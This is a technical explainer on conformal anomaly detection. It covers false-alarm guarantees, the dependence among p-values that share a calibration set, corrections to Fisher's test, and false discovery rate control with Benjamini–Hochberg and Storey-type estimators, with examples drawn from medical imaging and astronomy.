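Novello and colleagues propose replacing each measured false positive rate with an upper bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds hold at every threshold at once, so they remain valid even if someone picks the threshold after seeing the results. The simplest bound adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to each rate, where n is the number of inliers. For δ = 0.01, this adds 16 percentage points with 100 inliers, 5 points with 1,000, and 1.6 points with 10,000. They prefer a bound computed by simulation, which is tighter at the low false positive rates that matter most in practice. They correct the AUROC by using the bounds to redraw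 the curve of detection rate against false positive rate.

They applied this to 18 scores from OpenOOD, a widely used image benchmark. At δ = 0.01, the correction typically lowered the AUROC by one to two points and raised the false positive rate by two to three. For example, with CIFAR-10 images as inliers and similar-looking images as outliers, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC fell from 90.7 to 89.7 out of 100, and its false positive rate rose from 34.5% to 36.7%. Corrections were larger and more variable on ADBench, an anomaly detection benchmark with many small data sets.

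Novello and colleagues note that papers often rank a new method first by a fraction of a point, which is less than the correction. This is a good reason to distrust small leads, but the corrected figures don't show which score is better. All the scores are computed on the same inliers, so their errors partly cancel in a comparison, and the correction lowers most of the figures by similar amounts. Testing the difference between two scores would show this more directly.

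The correction also leaves out a larger source of uncertainty, the choice of outliers. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 93.5 for outliers very different from the inliers and 81.8 for similar ones, a gap several times the size of the correction. For similar outliers, catching 95% of them meant flagging 35% of inliers on CIFAR-10 and about 55% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, even with the best of the 18 scores. On CIFAR-100, the best score by this measure was softmax confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed as a simple baseline in 2016.

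### Departures that a score cannot detect

A p-value test can do worse than random flagging while still meeting its false alarm guarantee. One of the 18 scores had an AUROC of 39 on ImageNet-200 when the outliers were very different images, so outliers usually scored as less unusual than inliers.

Likelihood can fail in the same way. A deep generative model learns the distribution of its training images and can assign a probability density, or likelihood, to a new one, with low likelihood taken as a sign of an outlier. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images.

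This can happen even with a perfect model. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that each number in an inlier were drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The likelihood is highest when all the numbers are zero, which gives a plain grey image. Inliers are never close to this image, because their squared distance from it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78. If the score is minus the likelihood, the grey image scores below every calibration image and gets a p-value of 1, although it looks nothing like an inlier. A score that measured how far the squared distance was from 3,072, in either direction, would flag the grey image. But it would miss any outlier at the usual distance, such as one made of a single repeated pattern.

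Magesh and colleagues cite an argument by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that, for any score, one can construct outliers that it detects poorly. One construction is to choose unfamiliar images whose scores have the same distribution as those of inliers, so that their p-values do too. Another uses only familiar images. Suppose a faulty scanner at the hospital sends the same ordinary slide again and again. Its output has a different distribution from the calibration set, so every image is an outlier by definition, but testing images one at a time could not reveal this. A guarantee on power therefore needs some assumption about which outliers may occur.

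Telescope surveys find thousands of short-lived events each year, such as exploding stars, and astronomers identify them from their spectra, which record brightness at each wavelength. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on seven classes of event and tested 16 anomaly scores on 289 spectra from 11 rare classes left out of training. The hardest cases closely resembled a known class. For example, the classifier labelled 10 of 11 blazars (galaxies with a jet pointing towards Earth) as cataclysmic variables (a type of double star), with an average confidence of 0.79.

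At a 1% false alarm rate, a combination of the uncertainty scores, including softmax confidence, caught 7.6% of the rare spectra. The density scores caught 27.7% and the distance scores 29.8%. A model that combined all 16 scores caught 34.3%. Retraining the network with examples of rare events raised this to 82.4%. Those examples came from the same rare classes, so the figure may be too optimistic for a class nobody has seen. Even after retraining, the system caught only 5 of 11 blazars and 4 of 10 calcium-rich events, which look much like ordinary supernovae.

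### False alarms within subgroups

Sasli and colleagues also report a result that appears to violate the guarantee. They calibrated their combined anomaly score on 1,669 inlier spectra and tested it on 1,670 others. With a cutoff of 0.05, the overall false alarm rate was 5.1%, or 6.0% when they ranked each spectrum only against calibration spectra with the same predicted class. But the rate was 24.6% among the fifth of test inliers with the highest anomaly scores and zero among the rest.

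The 24.6% is the share of inliers flagged among those that already look most unusual. It follows almost entirely from the overall rate:

1. A cutoff of 0.05 flags about 5 of every 100 inliers.
2. These are the ones with the highest scores, so all 5 are among the 20 highest-scoring inliers.
3. The false alarm rate among those 20 is therefore 5/20, or 25%.

Ranking within predicted classes changes this only slightly. The same arithmetic gives 50% for the top tenth and 100% for the top twentieth, whether the score is perfect or useless. Sasli and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is a mathematical property of the method, not a calibration failure. The share of alarms that are false is a different quantity, which depends on how many rare events the survey finds.

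They nevertheless propose a fix, which sets a separate threshold for each combination of predicted class and fifth of the anomaly score. In their tests, this brought the false alarm rate to just under 5% in every fifth, while ordinary thresholds gave 17.6% in the top fifth. (This comparison flags spectra by the classifier's lack of confidence instead of the anomaly score, which probably explains why the figure is 17.6% and not 24.6%.) However, a stricter threshold in the top fifth can only reduce the number of outliers caught there, and most outliers should be in that fifth. In exchange, the method allows more false alarms among the spectra that look least anomalous.

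Subgroups that do not depend on the anomaly score are more informative. With a cutoff of 0.025, the false alarm rate was 21% among inliers that the classifier labelled as tidal disruption events, in which a black hole tears a star apart, and 8% among those it labelled as cataclysmic variables. An astronomer studying either class would see far more false alarms than the overall rate suggests. This happened even though Sasli and colleagues had ranked scores within each predicted class, which should prevent it because inliers with the same predicted class are exchangeable. They attribute the excess to small calibration sets, with 42 and 60 spectra for the two classes.

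Another possible cause is a threshold computed without the "+1" in the p-value formula, which would raise the false alarm rate most in the smallest classes. For superluminous supernovae, an unusually bright type, they had 32 calibration spectra, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/33, or about 0.03, and a cutoff of 0.025 could never flag anything in that class. Yet they report a 4.3% false alarm rate there and say they detected every rare spectrum with that label. The p-value formula they give can't produce these figures. Leaving out the "+1" would explain how a class this small produced any alarms.

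## Dependence among p-values that share a calibration set, from 2021

The false alarm guarantee for a conformal p-value covers one new input. But the hospital would test thousands of slides against the same calibration images, so any quirk of those images would affect every p-value. Bates and colleagues, who posted their paper in 2021 and published it in 2023, worked out how strong the resulting dependence among the p-values is and which statistical tests it invalidates. Later work gave the exact joint distribution of the p-values for any number of inliers.

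### Why the p-values move together

In the earlier example with nine calibration images and a cutoff of 0.10, an unlucky calibration set led the hospital to flag more than a quarter of all inliers. A set with few high scores makes every new image look more unusual by comparison, which lowers all their p-values together.

For a fixed calibration set, the p-values of separate inliers are independent, because each depends only on that inlier's own score. But the 10% false alarm rate holds only on average over calibration sets, and across those sets the p-values are dependent. A flag on one inlier suggests that the calibration scores are low, which makes a flag on the next inlier more likely. Many standard tests need p-values that are valid and independent at the same time, which conformal p-values with a shared calibration set are not.

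The online detectors described earlier avoid this dependence because they add each new example to the comparison set after testing it. Angelopoulos and colleagues draw the same contrast in their textbook. The hospital could also get independent p-values by using a separate calibration set for each slide, but it would need 3,000 sets for its 3,000 slides.

### A small correlation that adds up

Bates and colleagues proved that the p-values of any two inliers have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2), as long as no scores are tied. The proof only needs ranks:

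1. Pool the two inlier scores with the n calibration scores. All orders of these n + 2 numbers are equally likely.
2. The two p-values are equal when no calibration score lies between the two inlier scores, so that they are neighbours in the ranking. The probability of this is 2/(n + 2).
3. Independent p-values would be equal with probability 1/(n + 1), which is only about half as large.
4. All pairs of unequal values are equally likely. The second p-value therefore behaves like a copy of the first with probability 1/(n + 2), and like an independent draw otherwise.

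The correlation between two of the p-values equals the copying probability. This correlation stays the same if the hospital replaces each p-value with a function of it, such as its logarithm, or a 1 for a flag and a 0 for no flag.

With 1,000 calibration images the correlation is about 0.001, which looks negligible. But a batch of m inliers contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and every pair adds to the variance of a sum. If each term has variance V, the sum has variance

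mV × (1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2)),

or about 1 + m/n times the variance for independent p-values.

With 999 calibration images, 3,000 new inliers and a cutoff of 0.05, the expected number of false alarms is 150, whether or not the p-values are independent. If they were independent, the number would fall between about 127 and 173 in 95% of cases. Sharing a calibration set widens that range to about 103 to 197.

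Testing more images does not remove this extra variation. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, derived the variance of the share of inliers with p-values at or below a cutoff t. When t is a multiple of 1/(n + 1), it is

t(1 − t) × (1/m + (1 − 1/m)/(n + 2)).

The 1/m term vanishes as the batch grows, but the other term approaches 1/(n + 2). In the example, the standard deviation of the false alarm rate can't fall below about 0.7 percentage points, however many images the hospital tests. Smoothing the p-values with random numbers doesn't solve this problem because, as *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) notes, independent random draws don't remove the dependence that comes from the calibration sample.

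### How Fisher's test fails

The extra variance causes the most trouble when a test adds up evidence from many inputs. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a batch of m slides contains any outliers at all. Fisher's combination test, a standard method from the 1920s, uses the statistic

T = −2 × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ).

Low p-values make T large, so many slightly unusual slides can together give a strong result even if none would be flagged alone.

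If the p-values were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each term would have mean 2 and variance 4, and T would follow a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which has mean 2m and variance 4m. Fisher's test reports an outlier if T exceeds the 95th percentile of this distribution, so it should give a false alarm for 5% of clean batches.

With conformal p-values, the mean of T hardly changes, but the variance rises to about 4m(1 + m/n). If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the variance is four times as large and the standard deviation doubles. The 95th-percentile cutoff for independent p-values, 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, is then only 0.82 of the new standard deviations above it. A normally distributed quantity exceeds that level 20.5% of the time, so about one clean batch in five gives a false alarm.

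The error rate also varies greatly between calibration sets. For a given set, it is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

1.645 + √(m/n) × W,

where W is itself a standard normal variable whose value depends on the calibration set. A negative W means that the calibration scores are too low, so inliers look too unusual. The table applies the formulas of Bates and colleagues to several batch sizes, for a test with a nominal error rate of 5%.

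| Batch size | Average error rate | Error rate for the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 5.8% | at least 10.8% |
| n | 12.2% | at least 35.8% |
| 3n | 20.5% | at least 71.7% |
| 10n | 31.0% | at least 99.2% |

The median calibration set has an error rate of 5% at every batch size, so the excess comes from the unlucky sets. Fisher's test assumes that the calibration set matches the inlier distribution exactly. No finite sample does, and with a large enough batch the test detects the mismatch, which the hospital would then mistake for outliers.

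These figures are limits for large calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration images and a batch of 3,000, the average error rate is closer to 17%, because conformal p-values cannot be arbitrarily close to zero and the terms of T average slightly less than 2. Small batches are much safer because the variance rises less, by only about 1% with 1,000 calibration images and a batch of ten.

### Repairing the test

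An obvious repair is to divide T by √(1 + m/n), the factor by which its standard deviation has grown. But this also shrinks the mean. With m = 3n, the mean would fall from 2m to m, and the test would almost never detect anything. Bates and colleagues shrink only the distance from the mean. Their corrected statistic is equivalent to

T′ = 2m + (T − 2m)/√(1 + m/n),

which the hospital compares with the same chi-square percentile as before. For 1,000 calibration images and 3,000 test images, the original test reports an outlier when T exceeds about 6,181. The corrected test requires about 6,363.

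This brings the average error rate back to 5% for large samples, but a tenth of calibration sets still give an error rate above 14%. To keep the rate at or below 5% for 90% of calibration sets, the hospital would have to divide by 2.35 instead of 2 in this example, which raises the threshold to about 6,426 and reduces power somewhat.

Another option is a test that already allows for a finite reference sample. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) shows that averaging the conformal p-values is equivalent to using the Mann–Whitney statistic. This statistic, published in 1947, counts the pairs of calibration and test images in which the test image scores higher. Its standard variance, nm(n + m + 1)/12, is exactly the variance implied by the correlation of 1/(n + 2). The classical test needs no correction because it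 already treats both groups as random samples.

Some tests, such as Simes's, remain valid under positive dependence. Simes's test sorts the m p-values and reports an outlier if, for some i, the i-th lowest is at most αi/m. It works best when a few outliers are extreme, while Fisher's test works best when a batch has many mild ones. Bates and colleagues simulated the second case with batches of ten points, in which either none or half were outliers. Fisher's test detected almost all the batches with outliers and Simes's test detected none, so using a test that is robust to dependence can greatly reduce power.

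### Positive regression dependence

Simes's test remains valid because the p-values have a property called positive regression dependence on a subset, or PRDS. *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control* (2008) credits the definition to a 2001 paper by Benjamini and Yekutieli. Roughly, PRDS means that learning one inlier has a higher p-value never makes high p-values less likely for the batch as a whole.

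The formal definition uses increasing sets. A set A of possible results for the batch is increasing if raising any of the p-values in a result never takes it out of A. "All p-values are above 0.05" describes an increasing set, as does "at most ten p-values are at or below 0.05". "Exactly ten p-values are at or below 0.05" does not, because raising one of the ten would leave only nine. The p-values p = (p₁, …, pₘ) are PRDS on the inliers if, for every inlier i and every increasing set A,

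P(p ∈ A | pᵢ = x) never decreases as x increases.

The "subset" in the name is the set of inliers. The condition must hold whenever pᵢ is an inlier's p-value, but A can also involve the p-values of outliers.

PRDS is stronger than positive correlation between every pair, and it is often hard to verify in applications. For conformal p-values, Bates and colleagues could prove it directly. They assume that the inliers are independent of one another and of the calibration data. The idea is that one inlier's p-value is informative about the other test images only through what it reveals about the calibration set:

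1. Pool inlier i's score with the n calibration scores and sort them. The inlier's rank carries no information about the n + 1 sorted values.
2. Remove the inlier's score from the pool. What remains is the calibration set.
3. A higher p-value means that the inlier ranked lower, so the removed score was smaller and the remaining calibration scores are at least as high in every position.
4. Higher calibration scores can only raise the p-values of the other test images.

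For example, suppose the pool is 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. If inlier i has p = 1/4, its score is 0.9 and the calibration set is 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. If it has p = 3/4, its score is 0.4 and the calibration set is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Another image that scores 0.5, whether an inlier or an outlier, gets p = 2/4 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

When scores can tie, Bates and colleagues break the ties at random, separately for each test image, and PRDS still holds.

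PRDS is enough for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, but it does not make Fisher's test valid, because positive dependence inflates the variance of T. PRDS can also fail to hold when users weight the calibration images to allow for covariate shift. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) gives a counterexample.

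### The exact joint distribution

PRDS gives the direction of the dependence but not its size, and the correlation covers only two p-values at a time. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, found the full joint distribution for any number of inliers. It is the same as drawing balls from a Pólya urn, a classic model in which each draw makes its own colour more common:

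1. Put n + 1 balls in an urn, one for each possible p-value from 1/(n + 1) to 1.
2. Draw a ball at random. Its label is the first inlier's p-value.
3. Return the ball together with another that has the same label.
4. Draw again for the next inlier, and repeat.

After i inliers, the probability that the next p-value equals j/(n + 1) is therefore

(1 + number of earlier p-values equal to j/(n + 1)) / (n + 1 + i).

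With nine calibration images, the urn starts with ten balls, and at a cutoff of 0.10 only the ball labelled 1/10 leads to a flag. The first inlier is flagged with probability 1/10. If it is flagged, the probability for the second is 2/11, and if both are flagged, the probability for the third is 3/12. All three are therefore flagged with probability 1/220, compared with 1/1,000 for independent p-values. The next table shows the number of false alarms among ten inliers.

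| Inliers flagged, of 10 | Shared calibration set | Independent p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 38.7% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| 3 or 4 | 10.2% | 6.9% |
| 5 or more | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Batches average one false alarm in both columns. With a shared calibration set, batches with no false alarms and batches with many are both more common. Batches with five or more are about 13 times as likely as under independence.

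The urn rule follows from counting gaps. Nine calibration scores divide the number line into ten gaps, one for each possible p-value. Each test score splits a gap in two, so after i inliers there are 10 + i gaps. Under exchangeability, the next inlier's score is equally likely to fall into any of them, whatever their widths. If k earlier test scores fell in one of the original ten gaps, they cut it into k + 1 pieces, so the next score is k + 1 times as likely to land there as in an undivided gap.

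An extreme case is a calibration set with only one image. Every p-value is then either 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the test image scores above or below the calibration image. Among 100 inliers, the number with p = 1/2 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, because the calibration image is equally likely to have any rank among all 101 images. If the p-values were independent, about half of them would be 1/2.

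If the n + m scores are exchangeable and have no ties, the joint distribution of the inlier p-values does not depend on the kind of data or on the score function. This is because the p-values depend only on the order of the scores, and every order is equally likely.

This makes the distribution easy to simulate. Song and colleagues draw n + m uniform random numbers, treat n of them as calibration scores, compute p-values for the rest, and use the results to bound the share of false discoveries in a batch. The hospital could use the same simulation to find the correct threshold for Fisher's test at its own n and m, without relying on the large-sample formula. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) uses the joint distribution to combine evidence from several images that share an unknown class.

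Knowing the distribution also avoids a loss of power. Some methods for combining p-values are valid under any dependence, but Magnani and colleagues note that Simes's test dominates them and is itself not optimal for conformal p-values.

Gazin and colleagues' result requires the scores to be exchangeable but not independent. It therefore also covers methods that use the test images to help build the score, which usually makes the scores dependent. For these methods, the urn still describes the inliers' p-values on average over calibration sets, but the p-values may no longer be independent given a particular calibration set. The urn does not describe the outliers' p-values, because outliers are not exchangeable with the calibration images. Their p-values depend on how well the score separates them from inliers.

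## False discovery rate control with Benjamini–Hochberg, from 2021

A p-value cutoff limits the share of inliers that a detector flags, but not the share of its flags that are wrong. Suppose the hospital screens 100,000 images, of which 1% come from an unfamiliar scanner, and its test has 80% power at a cutoff of 0.05. It will flag about 4,950 of the 99,000 inliers and 800 of the 1,000 outliers, so 86% of its alarms will be false even though it flags only the intended 5% of inliers.

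A lower cutoff would help, but the hospital can't tell how much lower, because that depends on how many outliers the batch contains. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sets the cutoff using the batch's p-values. In 2021, two groups independently showed that BH's guarantee still holds for conformal p-values, even though these share a calibration set.

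### Which error rate to control

If a detector flags R inputs in a batch and F of them are inliers, the false discovery proportion (FDP) is F/R, or 0 if R is 0. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP. In the example with 1% outliers, the FDP is 0.86.

The FDR suits an operator who has to investigate every alarm. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank that flags unusual transactions and may have to review each one by hand and contact the customer. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the FDR informally as the share of investigation effort that is wasted.

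A false alarm rate is the better target when each falsely flagged inlier is harmed separately. If a flag delays a patient's diagnosis, patients with ordinary slides care about their own chance of a delay, which the FDR does not limit. When outliers are common, even a low FDR allows many false alarms. A hospital that correctly flags 40,000 outliers could add 4,444 false alarms and still have an FDP of 10%.

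The FDR also assumes that each flag is a separate discovery. Araz and Spannowsky chose not to use BH for their main analysis, which searched for one new particle in overlapping mass ranges. A real particle would raise the counts in several neighbouring ranges, so a list of flagged ranges would include the same discovery several times.

### How the procedure sets the cutoff

Given m p-values and a target α, BH works as follows:

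1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the i-th lowest with αi/m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this limit.
4. Flag the i inputs with the lowest p-values, or nothing if no p-value passes.

Suppose the hospital has 199 calibration images and a batch of ten new ones, and sets α = 0.1.

| Rank i | p-value | Limit αi/m | Estimated FDP, p × m/i |
|---|---|---|---|
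| 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 8.75% |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 6 to 10 | 0.2 or more | 0.06 to 0.10 | 20% or more |

BH flags four images, while a fixed cutoff of 0.1 would flag five. The last column shows how BH chooses them. If all ten images were inliers, about 10 × 0.035 = 0.35 of them would have a p-value of 0.035 or lower. That 0.35 is 8.75% of a list of four. BH flags the longest list for which this estimated share of false flags is at most α.

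BH can flag an image whose p-value exceeds its limit. If the third-lowest p-value were also 0.035, it would be above its limit of 0.03, but BH would still flag all four images because the fourth p-value is within its limit.

The next table again uses the batch of 100,000 images. To isolate the effect of the number of outliers, we assume the score is good enough to catch 80% of them at any cutoff.

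| Share of outliers | FDP with a fixed cutoff of 0.05 | Cutoff set by BH, α = 0.1 | FDP with BH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.00009 | 10.0% |
| 1% | 86% | 0.0009 | 9.9% |
| 10% | 36% | 0.009 | 9.0% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.042 | 5.0% |

The BH cutoff is almost 500 times higher in the last row than in the first, even though BH does not take the number of outliers as an input. With a real score, power would fall as the cutoff falls, so BH would catch fewer than 80% of the outliers when they are rare.

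### Why positive dependence does no harm

The FDPs in the last column are all close to π₀α, where π₀ is the share of inliers in the batch. Bates and colleagues proved that BH on conformal p-values has an FDR of at most π₀α, for any score without ties, if the inliers are independent of one another and of the calibration data. The original 1995 theorem required independent p-values. According to *Adaptive FDR control under independence and dependence* (2007), Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it in 2001 to p-values that are PRDS, which means that a higher p-value for one inlier never makes high p-values less likely in the rest of the batch. Conformal p-values are PRDS. The result remains a standard starting point for new methods, including the one in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026).

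Each flagged inlier adds 1/R to the FDP, so a false flag does most damage when there are few other flags. The guarantee could fail if inliers tended to get low p-values in just those batches where BH flags little else. PRDS rules this out. The proof follows an approach from *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control*, which separates what the algorithm must do from what the p-values must satisfy:

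1. BH flags inlier i as one of R inputs only if its p-value pᵢ is at most αR/m.
2. If R were a fixed number r, this would happen with probability at most αr/m. The inlier would add 1/r each time, so its average contribution to the FDP would be at most α/m, whatever the value of r.
3. In reality R varies with pᵢ. Splitting the contribution by the value of R shows that it is at most α/m times the sum, over r from 1 to m, of P(R = r | pᵢ ≤ αr/m).
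4. Each term in the sum equals P(R ≤ r | pᵢ ≤ αr/m) − P(R ≤ r − 1 | pᵢ ≤ αr/m).
5. Under PRDS, allowing higher values of pᵢ never makes a short list of flags less likely. The subtracted probability is therefore at least P(R ≤ r − 1 | pᵢ ≤ α(r − 1)/m), which is the positive part of the previous term.
6. When the terms are added up, everything cancels except the last positive part, which is 1. Each inlier therefore contributes at most α/m, and the π₀m inliers together contribute at most π₀α.

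Without any assumption about dependence, the hospital would need the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For a batch of ten, this divides every limit by 2.9, and BH would then flag none of the images in the example.

### A proof that removes one score at a time

The other proof from 2021 does not use PRDS. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, rewrote BH as a rule that counts scores. For any score threshold, let C be the number of calibration scores above it and R the number of test scores above it. The estimated FDP is then

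(C + 1)/(n + 1) × m/R.

A threshold starts below every score and rises past one score at a time until the estimate is at most α. BH flags the test inputs still above it. In the ten-image example, the threshold stops when four test scores and seven calibration scores remain above it, which makes the estimate 8/200 × 10/4 = 0.10.

Let F be the number of inliers among the R test inputs. At the stopping point, the estimate is at most α, which implies that

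FDP = F/R ≤ α × (n + 1)/m × F/(C + 1).

The remaining step is to find the average of F/(C + 1) at that point. At the start of the scan, all the inliers and calibration scores are above the threshold, so the ratio is π₀m/(n + 1). Under exchangeability, each remaining inlier or calibration score is equally likely to be the next of these to drop out.

Suppose three inliers and four calibration scores remain, so the ratio is 3/5, or 0.60. The next score to drop out is an inlier with probability 3/7, which lowers the ratio to 2/5, or a calibration score with probability 4/7, which raises it to 3/4. The expected ratio is still 0.60. This holds for any numbers as long as at least one calibration score remains. Once none remain, the ratio can only fall.

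A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and a supermartingale is one whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. For either kind of process, a stopping rule based only on what has happened so far cannot raise the average above its starting value. The average of F/(C + 1) at the stopping point is therefore at most π₀m/(n + 1), and substituting this into the inequality gives an FDR of at most π₀α.

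In *A Power and Prediction Analysis for Knockoffs with Lasso Statistics*, Weinstein, Barber and Candès (2017) had already applied this argument to choosing which variables belong in a regression. They added fake variables that could have no effect and used them as the calibration set.

The martingale proof assumes only that the inlier and calibration scores are exchangeable, whereas the PRDS proof assumes they are independent. In one simulation by Mary and Roquain, the scores had a slight negative correlation. BH exceeded its target false discovery rate with exact p-values from the known inlier distribution, but not with conformal p-values.

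Mary and Roquain also proved that the FDR is at least

π₀ × m/(n + 1) × (α(n + 1)/m, rounded down to a whole number).

If α(n + 1)/m is a whole number, this lower bound equals the upper bound, and the FDR is exactly π₀α. In the ten-image example, α(n + 1)/m is 0.1 × 200/10 = 2, so a batch with six inliers has an FDR of exactly 6%, however easy or hard the outliers are to detect. With 249 calibration images it would be 2.5, and the FDR would lie between 0.08π₀ and 0.10π₀. The bounds differ because the estimate can jump from above α to well below it in one step. If α(n + 1)/m is less than 1, the lower bound is zero, and BH may be unable to flag anything in some batches.

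### Faint galaxies

Mary and Roquain developed their theory for a search for distant galaxies. The MUSE instrument on the Very Large Telescope records images at thousands of wavelengths, and a faint galaxy appears as a small peak in brightness. Noise also produces peaks, and its exact distribution is unknown, so the astronomers built a calibration set from the same data by taking every local minimum and reversing its sign. If the noise is symmetric, these reversed minima have the same distribution as the peaks caused by noise.

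The data contained 2.3 million reversed dips and 3.3 million peaks to test. With a target false discovery rate of 0.2, BH flagged 105 peaks, and 14 reversed dips were above the same threshold. Scaling the 14 up to the larger number of peaks gives an estimated 20 or so false discoveries, or 19% of the flagged peaks.

All of this depends on the noise being symmetric. Mary and Roquain observed that peaks and reversed dips had similar distributions at low and middle values. But the flagged peaks have the highest values, where the galaxies themselves make the two distributions differ, so the comparison can't confirm that the noise is symmetric where it matters most.

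### Estimating the share of inliers

When outliers are common, BH is stricter than it needs to be. If half the images in a batch are outliers, a target of 0.1 gives an FDR of at most 0.05, and the hospital could have flagged more images. If it knew π₀, it could run BH with a target of α/π₀ instead. John Storey proposed an estimate in the early 2000s:

π̂₀ = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ)).

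Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, often 0.5. Inlier p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should be above 0.5, while most outliers should have low p-values. Suppose a batch of 1,000 images contains 500 inliers and 500 outliers, and 250 of the inliers and 20 of the outliers have p-values above 0.5. The estimated proportion of inliers is then 271/500, or about 0.54. The hospital would run BH at 0.1/0.54, or about 0.18, which gives an FDR of roughly 9%.

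Bates and colleagues point out that this correction can break the FDR guarantee under PRDS. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a batch contains 100 inliers and no outliers, and all 100 p-values equal the same random number between 0 and 1. These p-values are PRDS, and plain BH with α = 0.1 flags the whole batch 10% of the time, so the FDR is 10%, as intended. With Storey's estimate and λ = 0.5, the count above λ is zero whenever the common p-value is 0.5 or lower. The estimate of π₀ is then 1/50, the target rises to 0.1 × 50 = 5, and BH flags every image. This happens in half of all batches, so the FDR is 50%.

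Bates and colleagues proved that, for conformal p-values, Storey's version keeps the FDR at or below α if λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1). Their proof relies on a conformal p-value never being lower than 1/(n + 1).

Gao and Roquain (2026) clarify the reason with a bound in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection*. An inlier contributes at most α/m times the average of 1/π̂₀ to the FDR, where π̂₀ is calculated after setting the inlier's p-value to 0 and adding its score to the calibration scores. In the extreme case, 1/π̂₀ is 50 in half of all batches, so its average is about 25. For conformal p-values, calibration sets that make nearly all inliers look unusual are rare enough that this average is at most 1/π₀, so the π₀m inliers together contribute at most α. To get this exact result, Gao and Roquain also count p-values equal to λ, which raises π̂₀ slightly.

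### Choosing λ from the data

No value of λ is best for every batch. With a low λ, the estimate counts many outliers as inliers, while a high λ leaves few p-values to count, so the estimate is noisy. The hospital can't try several values and keep the lowest estimate, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.

Gao and Roquain's min-Storey estimator takes the lowest estimate over a range of λ and multiplies it by a correction factor. They find the factor by simulating inlier p-values, which is possible because their joint distribution is known. The factor approaches 1 as the batch and calibration set grow, and the FDR stays at or below α for any sample size.

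Their second estimator, interval-min-Storey, handles outliers with high p-values, such as the plain grey image, which has a likelihood score that makes it look less unusual than any inlier. Storey's estimate counts these outliers as inliers. Interval-min-Storey instead counts the p-values between two limits and searches for the interval with the lowest estimate, which may lie in the middle of the range. Their proof for this version requires a cap on the p-value cutoff, which the method chooses from the data.

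They illustrated both with simulated batches of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 calibration scores. Half of the inputs were outliers, and some of these had very low scores. The table shows averages over 400 repetitions.

| Estimator | Estimate of π₀ (true value 0.50) | Inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain BH) | 1.00 | 99.7 |
| Storey, λ = 0.2 | 0.85 | 105.6 |
| Storey, λ = 0.5 | 0.82 | 106.8 |
| Storey, λ = 0.8 | 0.96 | 101.2 |
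| Min-Storey | 0.79 | 107.6 |
| Interval-min-Storey | 0.71 | 112.6 |

The interval version flagged 13% more inputs than plain BH and 5% more than the best of the three Storey estimates. Min-Storey flagged less than 1% more than that estimate, but using it did not require knowing in advance that 0.5 was the best of the three values. These figures include false flags, and some of the extra flags are false because all these methods gain power by using the part of the FDR allowance that plain BH leaves unused.

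Gao and Roquain also tested the estimators on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 2,000 calibration images and batches of 1,000. The inliers were animals in one test, making up 80% of the batch, and land animals and vehicles in the other, making up 20%. The two new estimators tended to have the highest power, with the interval version slightly behind because of its larger correction factor. The score was the total probability that a classifier gave to the outlier classes, so it requires a classifier that can already recognize those classes, which a hospital would not have for images from an unfamiliar scanner.

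Gao and Roquain proved that, for large samples and small α, the interval version has nearly the highest power of any method that controls the FDR by running BH with an estimate of π₀. This comparison holds the score fixed. The gains in the table are small compared with the differences between scores in earlier sections, so a hospital with limited time should probably improve its score first.

### Two demonstrations

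Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the whole procedure on Shuttle, a public benchmark for anomaly detection. They scored points with an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. With 1,000 calibration points and a target of 0.2, BH flagged 99% of the outliers, and 18% of its flags were false. They report the 18% as an empirical FDR, but it is one FDP because it comes from a single run. It could have been above 0.2 without contradicting the theorem, and a value below 0.2 is only weak evidence for the theorem.

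Araz and Spannowsky repeatedly simulated a physics search over 200 candidate regions, ten with a signal and 190 with only background, and computed one conformal p-value per region. A fixed cutoff of 0.05 would flag nine or ten background regions by chance, about as many as there are signal regions. In one run with a target false discovery rate of 0.1, Benjamini–Hochberg flagged all ten signal regions and two background regions.

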